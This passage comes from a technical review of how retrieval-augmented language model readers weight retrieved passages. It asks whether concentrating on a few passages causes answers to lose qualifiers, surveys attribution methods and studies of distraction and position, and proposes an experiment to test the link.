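RAG-Sequence treats a single unidentified passage as the source of the entire answer. RAG-Token allows each token to come from a different passage. For an answer of one token, the two formulas are identical. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the two models did about equally well, with 44.5% exact matches for RAG-Sequence and 44.1% for RAG-Token. RAG-Token was better at writing *Jeopardy!*-style quiz questions, which often combine two facts.

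An invented example shows how the weights can make an answer lose its qualifier. Passage A describes Hartwell as its state's oldest college, and passage B describes it as the country's second-oldest. The reader has written "Hartwell is the country's" and must choose the next word (treating "second-oldest" as one token).

| Source of the prediction | "oldest" | "second-oldest" |
| --- | --- | --- |
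| Passage A alone | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Passage B alone | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Both, with weights of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Both, with equal weights | 0.375 | 0.475 |

With most of the weight on A, the probability of "oldest" is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.57, and the reader most likely writes that Hartwell is the country's oldest college. Passage B contradicts this, although both passages are correct. With equal weights, "second-oldest" wins. If w is the weight on A, the two words are equally likely when

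0.05 + 0.65w = 0.90 − 0.85w

which gives a w of about 0.57. Above that weight, the qualifier is more likely to go than to stay.

Weight is only part of the cause. Passage A contains nothing about the country, so a reader that gives "oldest" a probability of 0.70 based on A has already misapplied the passage. If the reader had given "oldest" only 0.25 from A, "second-oldest" would have had the higher combined probability, 0.22 to 0.21, even with the weights at 0.8 and 0.2.

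The same numbers show how much each passage contributed to a word. Passage A supplied 0.56 of the 0.57 for "oldest", or about 98%. Lewis and colleagues calculated these shares for a quiz question about Ernest Hemingway that RAG-Token had written from five passages. One passage dominated when the model began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and another when it began *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, the shares evened out. The reader could probably complete the titles from parametric memory, since BART finished both without retrieval when given the opening words. So a passage can determine how a phrase begins while memory supplies the rest.

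### Weights that change with each word

RAG-Token discards these shares after each word and goes back to its original weights. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *BERAG*, carry them forward instead. Their method, designed for questions about images, applies Bayes' rule after each word, which raises the weight of the passages that made that word likely:

new weight of A = old weight of A × P(word | A) ÷ Σ_z [old weight of z × P(word | z)]

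Once the reader has written "oldest", A's weight rises from 0.80 to 0.8 × 0.70 ÷ 0.57, or about 0.98. Under RAG-Token it stays at 0.80.

Here, updating the weights makes the reader less likely to correct its error. It could still do so by continuing "oldest after Ashby", where Ashby is the one older college. Suppose the probability of "after" is 0.60 given B and 0.02 given A. The overall probability of "after" is then about 0.14 with RAG-Token's fixed weights, but only 0.03 with the updated weights.

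But updating can also prevent the error. The calculation assumed that the weights were still 0.8 and 0.2 when the reader reached "oldest". If "country's" had been four times as likely under B as under A, writing that word would have brought the weights to 0.5 each, and "second-oldest" would have been the most likely choice.

Even with its updates, BERAG scores a complete answer using the RAG-Sequence formula, because when the probabilities of successive tokens are multiplied together, each denominator cancels against the total from the step before. BERAG differs from RAG-Sequence in its starting weights and its training. The starting weights come from a small network that Chen and colleagues train together with the reader, and the training shifts weight towards documents that make the correct answer likely. These weights are good at picking relevant documents. On E-VQA, a test with questions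 about images and Wikipedia articles, reordering the search system's top 50 results by the starting weights raised the share of questions with a correct document ranked first from 39.5% to 59.7%.

Chen and colleagues compared BERAG with an ordinary fine-tuned reader that received all its documents in one prompt. Both used the model Qwen3-VL-8B. The scores are out of 100:

| Test | Documents retrieved | One prompt | BERAG |
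| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E-VQA | 5 | 59.4 | 63.4 |
| E-VQA | 50 | 55.5 | 71.8 |
| Infoseek | 5 | 36.4 | 44.3 |
| Infoseek | 50 | 37.5 | 42.2 |

BERAG's formula also guarantees that the order of the documents doesn't affect its score. For 256 E-VQA questions, Chen and colleagues moved the correct document to different places in a list of 20. BERAG's score stayed the same, while the original Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL models, given all the documents in one prompt, lost more than 10 points when the correct document was not among the first four.

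Some of BERAG's advantage may come from its training data. For these two tests, Chen and colleagues trained it on pairs of documents that always included a correct one, but they trained the ordinary reader on the top five search results, which sometimes included none. They did not test BERAG with fixed weights, so the effect of updating the weights is unclear. BERAG also needs this special training to work well, so it cannot simply be added to an existing reader.

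One of BERAG's errors is especially relevant to lost qualifiers. When asked which company ranked first in research spending, BERAG put its weight on the correct slide in a presentation but still named the wrong company, probably because it mistook an index number on the left of the slide for the rank.

### Passages that meet inside the network

A reader that sees one passage at a time cannot compare passages. In the guidebook example, the passage that calls Hartwell the state's oldest college gives the reader no reason to write "public", and the passage that limits the rankings to public colleges does not mention Hartwell. Better weights might not fix this, because the correct claim depends on reading both passages together.

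*Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced Fusion-in-Decoder, which combines passages after encoding them separately. The encoder turns each passage, together with its title and the question, into lists of numbers, one list per token. The system joins the lists from all the passages end to end, and the decoder can draw on any part of them at every step as it writes the answer.

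In *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Sachan, Reddy and colleagues write the probability of an answer as the usual product of its token probabilities, each of which depends on all the retrieved passages at once. The product contains no sum over passages and no passage weights. The decoder could use the fact that A is about the state and B about the country to give "second-oldest" a probability of 0.95, whereas no weighted average of the two separate predictions could exceed 0.90.

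Encoding the passages separately also reduces computation, because the encoder's work grows in proportion to the number of passages. If they were joined into a single sequence, where every token can interact with every other, the work would grow with the square of that number. The order of the passages does not affect the prediction, since the encoder does not record each passage's position in the list (*Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, 2024).

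The smaller version of Fusion-in-Decoder gave 48.2% exact matches on Natural Questions, compared with 44.5% for RAG-Sequence. Increasing the number of passages from 10 to 100 improved Fusion-in-Decoder's accuracy by 3.5% on Natural Questions and 6% on TriviaQA, while most systems that copy an answer from a passage did best with 10 to 20. Izacard and Grave took this as evidence that such models are good at combining information from several passages. It is weaker evidence that they reconcile a claim in one passage with a limit in another, because more passages also make it more likely that at least one contains the answer, and these tests accept only short answers with little room for qualifiers.

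### All the passages in one prompt

Current readers usually receive the question and all the passages as one long sequence of tokens. Corallo (2026) explains in *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation* that this lets the model reason across documents but takes a long time to process, while encoding the documents separately is faster but stops them from interacting. Corallo's method encodes them separately and combines the model's predictions from each document at every token.

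In a single prompt, the passages interact through attention, a calculation that each layer of the model repeats in several parallel units called heads. *Warranted Attention* (2026) gives the standard form. Written out in full, it is

α_ij = exp(s(q_i, k_j)) ÷ Σ_m exp(s(q_i, k_m))

h_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

The score s(q_i, k_j) measures how relevant token j is at position i. The first line applies softmax, which turns these scores into attention weights α_ij that add up to 1. The second line uses the weights to average the values v_j, the information each token supplies. Small differences in score can produce very unequal weights. With two tokens, a score difference of about 1.4 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

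Fusion-in-Decoder's decoder uses the same calculation to read the encoded passages. In both designs, the weights apply to tokens rather than passages, and they vary across heads, layers and words of the answer. Adding up the weights on a passage's tokens gives a separate total for each head at each step. None of these totals is the passage's overall weight, so the two-passage calculation is only a simplified model of these readers.

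When passage B follows passage A in the same prompt, the model can draw on A while it processes B. The values at B's tokens may therefore contain information from A, so attention to those tokens may reflect both passages.

### What attention leaves out

Attention weights contain useful information about how much each passage counts as evidence, and they are a tempting measure because the model computes them anyway. *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering* (2020) averaged Fusion-in-Decoder's attention scores over all tokens, layers and heads to get one score per passage. When the reader kept only the ten highest-scoring passages, its accuracy dropped only to 46.8%.

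The attention weights alone don't measure how much information each token supplies, because a token's contribution also depends on the size of its value v_j (*Atlas*, 2022). A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value of size 1 contributes 0.6, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a value of size 5 contributes 1.0. *Warranted Attention* notes that whether a contribution supports the correct prediction also depends on its direction, on the other tokens and on what later parts of the model do with it.

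Models also give some attention to tokens that have little to do with the answer, and often give a lot to the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. *AttnComp* (2025) examined 16 heads in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the first token received substantially more attention when the passages were random Wikipedia text than when a search had retrieved them. A reader's attention can therefore be very concentrated even when the reader isn't relying on any passage.

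Different heads also attend to different parts of the text. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show this with an American football report and a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. As the model wrote its answer, one head attended strongly to the three distances in the report (27, 21 and 25 yards). Two other heads attended to parts of the report that seemed unrelated. Averaging over all heads mixes these patterns together.

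Researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions well before RAG became common. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that replacing a model's attention weights with very different ones often gave effectively the same prediction. For one negative film review, the two sets of weights highlighted different words but led to the same score. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) replied that such alternatives exist for some tasks, but that a simpler model performs better with the weights learned in training than with the substitutes. Both papers studied older kinds of network. Their results are compatible, since attention can carry information about which words matter without reliably explaining a particular prediction.

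### Removing a passage to measure its effect

A more direct test is to remove a passage and see how the probability of the answer changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure this as a difference of logarithms:

drop = log P(answer | all passages) − log P(answer | passages left after the removal)

In the two-passage example, removing A lowers the probability of "oldest" from 0.57 to 0.05, a drop of 2.43 in natural log probability. Removing B raises the probability from 0.57 to 0.70, so the drop is −0.21. The negative sign shows that B was evidence against the word. Attention weights can't show this because they are never negative.

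A removal test identifies the passage that caused a statement, but that passage may not support it. No passage supports the claim that Hartwell is the country's oldest college, so no citation for it would be accurate. A removal test would still identify passage A as the source of the error. This makes removal tests well suited to studying unfaithful claims.

Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi (2021), in *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, found that readers often answered from highly ranked passages that lacked the evidence. To train a better reader, they removed passages one at a time from the input of a Fusion-in-Decoder reader. They counted a passage as evidence if the reader failed only when that passage was missing, and as misleading if the reader succeeded only when it was missing.

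Removing one passage at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose a third passage repeats A, and the two copies have weights of 0.4 each. Removing one copy lowers the probability of "oldest" only from 0.57 to 0.48, while removing both lowers it to 0.05. Testing each passage alone avoids this problem, because either copy alone makes "oldest" likely. Sachan and colleagues use such a test to train their search system. They multiply the probability of the answer given one passage by that passage's search weight, which is Bayes' rule again, applied to the whole answer. But testing each passage alone cannot detect passages that matter only in combination.

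ContextCite removes random sets of sentences, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

log [P ÷ (1 − P)] ≈ b + Σ_i w_i v_i

Here P is the probability of the original statement, v_i is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is not, and w_i is the sentence's attribution score, an estimate of its effect. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences. So few can be enough because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences.

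Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how well the scores predicted the effects of new removals. The scores predicted them well for both models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Average attention did nearly as well on Llama but poorly on Phi, so it may be a reliable way to measure concentration in some readers but not others.

Another check is to plant text known to change the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in the source text. When those instructions changed the model's answer, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026) similarly tests its Influence Score, which measures the effect of each whole document, by planting misleading documents that lead to wrong answers and measuring how much each document contributed.

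Removal tests are slow, since ContextCite has to run the model 32 times for each answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* offers a cheaper alternative. Its method, AT2, learns from removals how far to trust each attention head, and scores a source s by

score(s) = Σ_h θ_h × (attention from head h to s)

where the sum runs over all heads in all layers and θ_h is the learned trust in head h. Training took 2,000 examples with 32 removals each. AT2 then matched methods that use many removals for every answer, even on a Phi model where average attention did badly. This suggests that much of the problem with attention lies in treating all heads alike.

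### What the scores can show about qualifiers

Even a good attribution score can mislead when the missing information is a single word. Deleting "second-" from passage B turns it into a false claim that Hartwell is the country's oldest college. The test then measures how the reader responds to a false passage rather than whether it neglects a word in a true one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of removing words less well than the effects of removing sentences, perhaps because words depend more on each other.

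Whole sentences can have the same problem. In their example, a sentence about John comes first, then one about Charlie, then "He sometimes visits San Francisco." If the sentence about Charlie is removed, "he" seems to mean John.

A source that supports a statement can also get a low score if the model learned the fact in training or if the statement follows from something earlier in the answer. If an answer gives a person's year of birth and then their age, the age may appear to depend on no source. Once the model has written that Hartwell is the country's oldest college, it may repeat the error with little further influence from passage A, so the best place to measure that influence is the word where the qualifier first disappears.

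Researchers would also have to turn the scores into shares to test for concentration. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) divides each document's influence by the total for all documents with positive influence. It counts a document as relevant to the answer if its share is more than 1.5 times an equal share, so the threshold for ten documents is 15%. The largest share would be a natural measure of concentration.

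For lost qualifiers, however, leaving out the negative scores discards useful information. In the two-passage example, passage A would get a share of 100% and B would be dropped, even though B's score helps to distinguish two ways of losing the qualifier. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, removing B changes the log-probability of "oldest" by 0.21, so the reader used B but gave A more weight. At weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the change is only about 0.01, so the reader barely used the passage with the qualifier.

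## Do readers rely on one passage, and does that cost them the qualifier?

The concentration hypothesis is that readers rely mostly on a few passages or sentences, and that this makes them lose qualifiers. There is fairly good evidence that readers concentrate in this way, although the degree varies a lot between models and questions. The evidence that this makes them lose qualifiers is only indirect, and much of it comes from tests where the answer was a single name or date.

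### A few passages get most of the weight

An early sign that readers rely on a few passages came from tests of Fusion-in-Decoder. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) gave this reader 100 passages for each question. On Natural Questions, an average of about 17 passages mentioned the correct answer. The researchers replaced it with a wrong answer of the same type, such as a different year, in every passage except the few with the highest attention scores.

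| Passages left unchanged | Reader gave the original answer | Reader gave the substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41.3% | 33.1% |
| 3 | 69.2% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 78.5% | 6.0% |

The reader usually gave the original answer when at most three passages supported it and about fourteen agreed on a different one. This probably overstates the reliance on a few passages, because the reader favoured the original answer even when the passages were evenly split. When Chen and colleagues replaced the original answer in a random half of the passages that mentioned it, the reader gave the original in 52% of cases and the substitute in 25%. They attribute this preference to what the model had learned in training.

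*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* measured the weight of each passage in more recent readers. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. With n passages, the value of passage d for one word of the answer is

φ_d = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {d}) − f(S) ]

S ranges over every possible selection of the other passages, and f(S) is the reader's output for that word when it has only the passages in S. The value is a weighted average of how much adding passage d to each selection changes the output. Unlike removing one passage at a time, this method gives credit to a passage that duplicates another, because some selections leave the duplicate out. Ten passages allow 1,024 selections, so the researchers estimated the values from 100 of them.

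Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B were tested on 400 questions, with ten passages per question. The split in influence was nearly binary. A few passages had high shares, and most of the others clustered around 5%, half the 10% that each would have under an equal split.

The passages that mattered most to the readers were often not the ones the search system ranked highest. Depending on the reader, the search system and the set of questions, the top-ranked search result fell outside the reader's top three passages for 16.0% to 77.5% of questions. If the two rankings were unrelated, this would happen for 70% of questions, so at the upper end of the range the search ranking had no visible relation to what the reader used.

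Ignoring the top-ranked passage can be right, because a search ranking only estimates relevance. But agreement was usually a good sign. Answers that contained a correct response were more than twice as likely to show high agreement as low on one set of questions, and more than four times as likely on another.

The passages in this study averaged only about 50 to 90 words. Each score covers a whole passage, so it can't show whether a reader that favoured the passage used every sentence in it.

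### Repeated claims

A claim can also dominate because several passages repeat it. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, studied this with GroupQA, which contains 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that take one side or the other. For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave each of four models up to ten documents that opposed the answer that model had given without any evidence. The documents were either distinct or paraphrases of a single one.

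| Model | Changed its answer after distinct documents | Changed its answer after paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

For Llama, distinct documents worked better when there were only one or two, but paraphrases worked better as the number grew. Naphade concludes that models treat repetition as consensus.

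There are other possible explanations. Three quarters of the documents in GroupQA are rated "weak", and one of the published examples is just a bibliography entry. Ten versions of one clear argument could reasonably persuade a model more than ten documents that barely address the question. A language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the argument sound more certain, as models often did in the tests by Belem and colleagues.

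The effect was weaker when the prompt already contained one document on each side. All the models then changed their answers less often. Distinct documents had more effect on Llama than paraphrases did, but paraphrases still had more effect on some smaller models. Llama was also 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the document supporting it came first.

GroupQA can't show lost qualifiers, because a "yes" or "no" answer can't include them. But it suggests a problem with measuring concentration passage by passage. If five passages repeat a claim, each may have a modest share of the weight while the claim has nearly all of it. A study of lost qualifiers should therefore add up the weight of all the passages that make the same claim.

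### Competing passages and longer prompts

Adding passages to a prompt makes it longer and gives the reader more plausible sources to choose from. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*. They gave two small models 20 extracts of 50 words each, only one of which contained the answer. In the first condition, the other 19 were the closest matches a keyword search could find. In the second, the researchers kept four of these and replaced 15 with poorer matches from the same collection, which kept the length nearly the same.

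| Reader | Answer extract alone | With 19 close matches | With 4 close and 15 poor matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

Replacing the competitors restored 6.0 of the 28.0 exact-match points that Phi-2 had lost and 4.5 of the 29.5 that Qwen had lost. Qwen's gain was small enough to be chance, although its answers did contain the correct response significantly more often. With 80-word extracts, Qwen's exact-match gain disappeared. Competition therefore matters, but it explains only part of the loss. The rest could come from the length of the prompt, the number of extracts or the four close matches.

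Newer models lose much less accuracy. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked 270 questions about long documents and added either unrelated documents or documents on the same topic that lacked the answer. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 74.8% with four unrelated documents and to 70.7% with four on the same topic. Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% in every condition. The two studies used different questions and documents, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but the results give little reason to expect current models to lose much accuracy when other documents are added.

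Some passages are much more distracting than others. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured this by showing a model a question q and a passage p that does not answer it, with an instruction to decline if the answer is missing:

distracting effect = 1 − P(model declines | q, p)

Placing a passage with a score above 0.8 beside one that contained the answer lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points across seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B. Passages with scores below 0.2 lowered it less. Better search systems also returned more distracting passages when they made mistakes, presumably because a passage that a good search system wrongly returns is also likely to mislead the reader.

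### Position in the prompt

Models often use the beginning and end of a prompt better than the middle, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in a controlled test with one relevant passage and four weak distractors. Qwen 2.5 7B was 82.7% accurate when the relevant passage came last and 79.0% accurate when it came second.

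The effect mostly disappeared when the passages came from a real search system. Putting the best-ranked passages in the model's favoured positions did no better than shuffling them. Cuconasu and colleagues explain that highly distracting passages also rank near the top, so the reordering moves them into the favoured positions too. With the stronger search systems, more than 60% of questions had at least one such passage in the top ten results.

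Position can matter far more in very long prompts. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a maths problem among other, solved maths problems in a prompt of about 64,000 tokens. MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems when they came at the end and 8% when they came in the middle. Three of four newer models stayed within 6 percentage points of their end-of-prompt accuracy. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four lost 16 to 56 points at the lengths tested.

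This is weak evidence about RAG, because the models had to work out which of many problems to solve, while a RAG prompt usually keeps the user's question separate from the passages. It does show that a model can answer from the wrong part of a prompt. When the problem to be solved was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end.

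### When concentration is the right response

If one passage answers the question and nine do not, a good reader should give that one nearly all the weight. This probably explains some of the concentration in the attribution study. When the researchers put five random passages before five retrieved ones, the retrieved ones still received more weight.

High concentration alone is therefore not a fault. If a reader gives 90% of the weight to a passage about Hartwell, and that passage contains everything the answer needs, the reader has done well. The same 90% could be harmful if the remaining passages contain a limit on the claim. Keeping the qualifier depends on whether the limiting words have enough weight to affect the answer.

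There is also a question of how well artificial tests represent real retrieval. Chen and colleagues edited their passages, GroupQA's repeated evidence came from a language model, and so did some of the most distracting passages. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared two artificial collections with DRUID, a set of 5,490 pairs in which a real fact-checked claim comes with a piece of evidence from the web. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B to judge each claim with and without the evidence, and rescaled the change in the probability of each verdict:

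- if the probability rises, change = (P_with − P_without) ÷ (1 − P_without)
- if it falls, change = (P_with − P_without) ÷ P_without

For example, if evidence raises the probability of "false" from 0.4 to 0.7, the change is 0.5, because the probability rose by half of the 0.6 it could have risen. The final score averages the changes for "true", "false" and "none", counting a change as positive if it goes in the direction the evidence supports.

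In the artificial collections, the models often moved away from evidence that refuted a claim. They rarely did this with DRUID, but they also responded less strongly to supporting evidence. Half of the automatically retrieved evidence was insufficient to settle the claim or had no clear stance, and the artificial collections leave out such evidence. An artificial test may therefore be a poor guide to the size of an effect in a working RAG system.

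Hagström and colleagues recorded hedge words among other properties of the evidence text, and found that no single property strongly predicted how much the models used the evidence. Models that ignored hedges would produce this result, but models that handled them well might too, because the method looked for hedge words anywhere in the evidence, and many may have had nothing to do with the claim. DRUID also pairs each claim with one piece of evidence at a time, so it does not test how models weigh several pieces together.

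### Does concentration cost the qualifier?

No published experiment appears to have varied how heavily readers rely on one passage and then counted lost qualifiers. The indirect evidence suggests different answers depending on where the qualifier is.

Readers can miss a qualifier even when it is in the same sentence as the claim and they have only one passage to read. Chen and colleagues edited every sentence that contained the answer to a question so that it no longer supported that answer. For a question about when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, for example, they changed a statement that the 1995 team won it to one that the team "might win" it. A reader with 100 passages still gave the original answer for 84.1% of questions, and a reader with only one passage did so for 88.8%. Relying on one passage and neglecting the others cannot explain the single-passage reader's errors,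 because it had no others.

Memory does not seem to be the main cause either. When the researchers replaced the answer in every passage, the readers gave the original answer in only 2.4% of cases with 100 passages and 10.1% with one. The readers apparently took the date from the edited sentence and ignored "might".

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing for lost qualifiers. But its reader had learned to answer with a short phrase, such as a year, so it couldn't write "might" and had little reason to decline. The hedge rarely stopped the reader from giving the answer, but that doesn't show how often a modern model that writes full sentences would leave the hedge out.

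Amiraz and colleagues give an example in which a modern model, Falcon-3-3B, was asked which film features the song "On the Road Again". One passage connected the song with the right film, *Honeysuckle Rose*. A second passage described a popular belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but corrected it in the same sentence. The model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Relying on the second passage could explain why it chose that film, but that passage also contained the correction. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, had about a 96% probability of declining to answer when given only the misleading passage.

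When a qualifier is in the same sentence as the claim, a reader can lose it without giving too much weight to one passage or sentence, and such overweighting does not explain the loss well. The single-sentence tests by Belem and colleagues also support this. Uneven weighting within the sentence could still be a cause, but these studies did not measure it.

The hypothesis is more plausible when the qualifier is in a different sentence or passage from the answer. If competing passages can make a reader miss the answer, they can presumably also make it miss a limit on the answer. A limiting passage may be especially easy to miss because it can have little in common with the question. A reader that classifies passages as relevant or irrelevant might well misclassify the guidebook's note about public colleges as irrelevant.

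Evidence that position affects faithfulness gives this hypothesis some support. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) asked models to summarise several documents or sections together. They matched each summary sentence with the document that best supported it, then measured how well that document supported it. In four of six collections, most models were less faithful to the middle documents than to those at the beginning and end. The hypothesis predicts this pattern if models give the middle less weight.

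The results were less consistent when Wan and colleagues moved the most important document. With that document in the middle, GPT-4o's summaries were least faithful for two of five collections but most faithful for two others. The researchers also did not measure how much weight each document received or separate lost qualifiers from other errors. The study therefore makes a link between weight and wording more plausible but does not test it directly.

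### An experiment that would test the link

A direct test would move the qualifier, change the concentration and record both the weights and the wording. Researchers could write several hundred facts about invented places and organisations, so that the reader could not know them from training. Each fact would come in three versions, with all the passages drawn from the same invented guidebook:

| Place of the limit | What the reader receives |
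| --- | --- |
| Same sentence | "Hartwell is the oldest public college in the state." |
| Next sentence | "Hartwell is the oldest college in the state. The ranking covers only public colleges." |
| Another passage | One passage calls Hartwell the oldest college in the state, and another explains that the guidebook ranks only public colleges |

Each version would need a low-concentration prompt, where the remaining passages describe other colleges, and a high-concentration prompt, where several of them instead paraphrase the sentence about Hartwell, as in GroupQA. Both prompts would have the same number of passages, the same total passage length and the limit in the same position, following the matched design of Repantis and colleagues. People should check the paraphrases, since a model might add or remove a qualifier while writing them.

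The question should ask for a full sentence about how Hartwell's age compares with that of other colleges, without mentioning public ones. People who do not know which prompt produced an answer would then calculate the loss rate:

L = answers that make the claim without its limit ÷ all answers that make the claim

Researchers would also have to confirm that the paraphrases increased concentration. Prompting the reader model to report which text it relied on would not work, because Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified the document that had most affected its answer for only 26% of 200 questions in Naphade's test. It would be better to score each sentence with Shapley values or another removal test, then add up the scores of all the sentences that make the same claim.

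The word where the qualifier disappears is useful for tracing a single error, but it is a poor place to measure concentration here. If removing the limiting sentence does not change the probability of "public", the answer will usually lack that word anyway, so the measure would largely repeat the result it is supposed to explain. Measuring concentration on other words of the answer, such as "Hartwell" and "oldest", avoids most of this circularity.

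The hypothesis predicts that higher concentration will increase losses when the limit is in another passage, but not when it is in the favoured sentence. The difference between these two effects is

[L_other(high) − L_other(low)] − [L_same(high) − L_same(low)]

Suppose the loss rate rises from 35% to 60% when the limit is in another passage but stays at 20% when the limit is in the same sentence. The 25-point difference between these changes would be strong evidence for the hypothesis. A difference near zero, despite a clear increase in measured concentration, would count against it. With loss rates around 30%, detecting a 10-point difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take roughly 660 independent answers in each of the four conditions. Using the same facts in every condition would probably reduce that number.

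A further condition would give the reader only the claim and the limit. If it left out the limit about as often as it did with other passages present, the problem would more likely be a failure to combine the two statements than too little weight on the limit. The experiment should then be repeated with real documents, because readers may treat retrieved web pages differently from a few tidy sentences about an invented college.

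## What else can turn “second-oldest” into “oldest”?

A reader can lose a qualifier without giving any passage or sentence too much weight. It might answer from parametric memory, or it might pick up the qualifier and lose it during later processing. The search step might not retrieve the qualifier, or the question might be worded in a way that favors the stronger claim. Each of these causes should produce some results that concentration would not, so experiments can tell them apart, although a single error can have several causes.

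### Memory that overrides the passage

Suppose the reader model learned in training that Hartwell is the state's oldest college, perhaps from the college's own advertising. If a passage calls Hartwell the second-oldest, the model may still write the answer it learned in training. This could happen with a well-known college but not with an invented one. If memory is the cause, the model should also drop "second-" mostly on questions it answers with "oldest" when given no passages. Concentration predicts neither pattern, because it depends on how the passages compete and not on what the model learned in training.

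Some high estimates of override come from *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026), which split 4,500 questions into about 35,000 smaller ones, called facets. Each of three models answered every facet from the passages alone, from the passages and memory together, and from memory alone. A facet counted as "overridden" if the answer from the passages alone failed but at least one of the other two succeeded.

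| Category | Medical questions | HotpotQA (general knowledge) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overridden: memory succeeded where the passages alone failed | 28.4% | 42.3% |
| Failed evidence: the search found nothing relevant | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Misaligned: the passages did not support the answer | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Helpful: the passages corrected the model | 38.1% | 37.6% |
| Robust: all three answers were correct | 19.0% | 13.6% |

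Elchafei and colleagues conclude that models ignore good evidence far more often than the search fails to find it. Their worked example casts doubt on this. One facet asked whether the American football player Billy Vessels had won the Heisman Trophy. The model declined to answer from the passages alone, but answered correctly when it could use memory. They label this an override, but their notes describe the retrieved evidence as insufficient. The model was probably right to decline, and its memory filled a gap instead of overriding the evidence.

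The figures for individual models raise the same doubt. All three models used the same facets and search system, so the search should have failed about equally often for each. On the medical questions, however, the failed-evidence rate was 20.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.1% for Llama 3 8B, while their override rates were 12.5% and 38.2%. Many cases probably fell into one category rather than the other because of how each model responded, so 28.4% and 42.3% may greatly overstate true override. The override cases also differ from lost qualifiers because the model's memory gave a correct answer, whereas with a lost qualifier the passage is right and the memory is wrong or incomplete.

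Facets that required a comparison, which are more relevant to "second-oldest", were the least stable in the study, and only about 7% of them got correct answers under all three conditions.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) had earlier tested the conflict more directly. It gave six models 1,294 questions, each with a document that contained the answer. When the document was right and a model's unaided answer was wrong, the models kept their wrong answer in only 4.1% to 7.4% of cases. For example, GPT-4o first gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, but changed this to 30 mg after reading the correct document.

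Wu and colleagues then altered the documents. GPT-4o accepted a false dose of 45 mg but rejected 300 mg and returned to its original answer of 20 mg. In general, the models followed a document less often the further it departed from their own answer. "Second-oldest" is close to "oldest", so this suggests that a model would usually accept the passage's version. However, the *ClashEval* questions asked directly for the disputed value, and a model might follow the passage less reliably for a rank that it mentions only in passing.

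The models in *ClashEval* are now old, but Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 systems in *RAG-Stress*, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the reverse problem. For questions that a model had answered correctly without documents, they edited one statement in a supporting passage so that it backed a false answer. One prompt told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. The other allowed it to prefer its own knowledge.

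On one set of trivia questions, the seven large models available through an API adopted the false answer in 20% to 25% of cases with the documents-first prompt and 8% to 13% with the other prompt, depending on where in the passage the answer appeared. So these models usually don't adopt a false answer from a passage when the prompt allows other answers. The unedited part of the passage may have helped, since it could still contain clues to the right answer.

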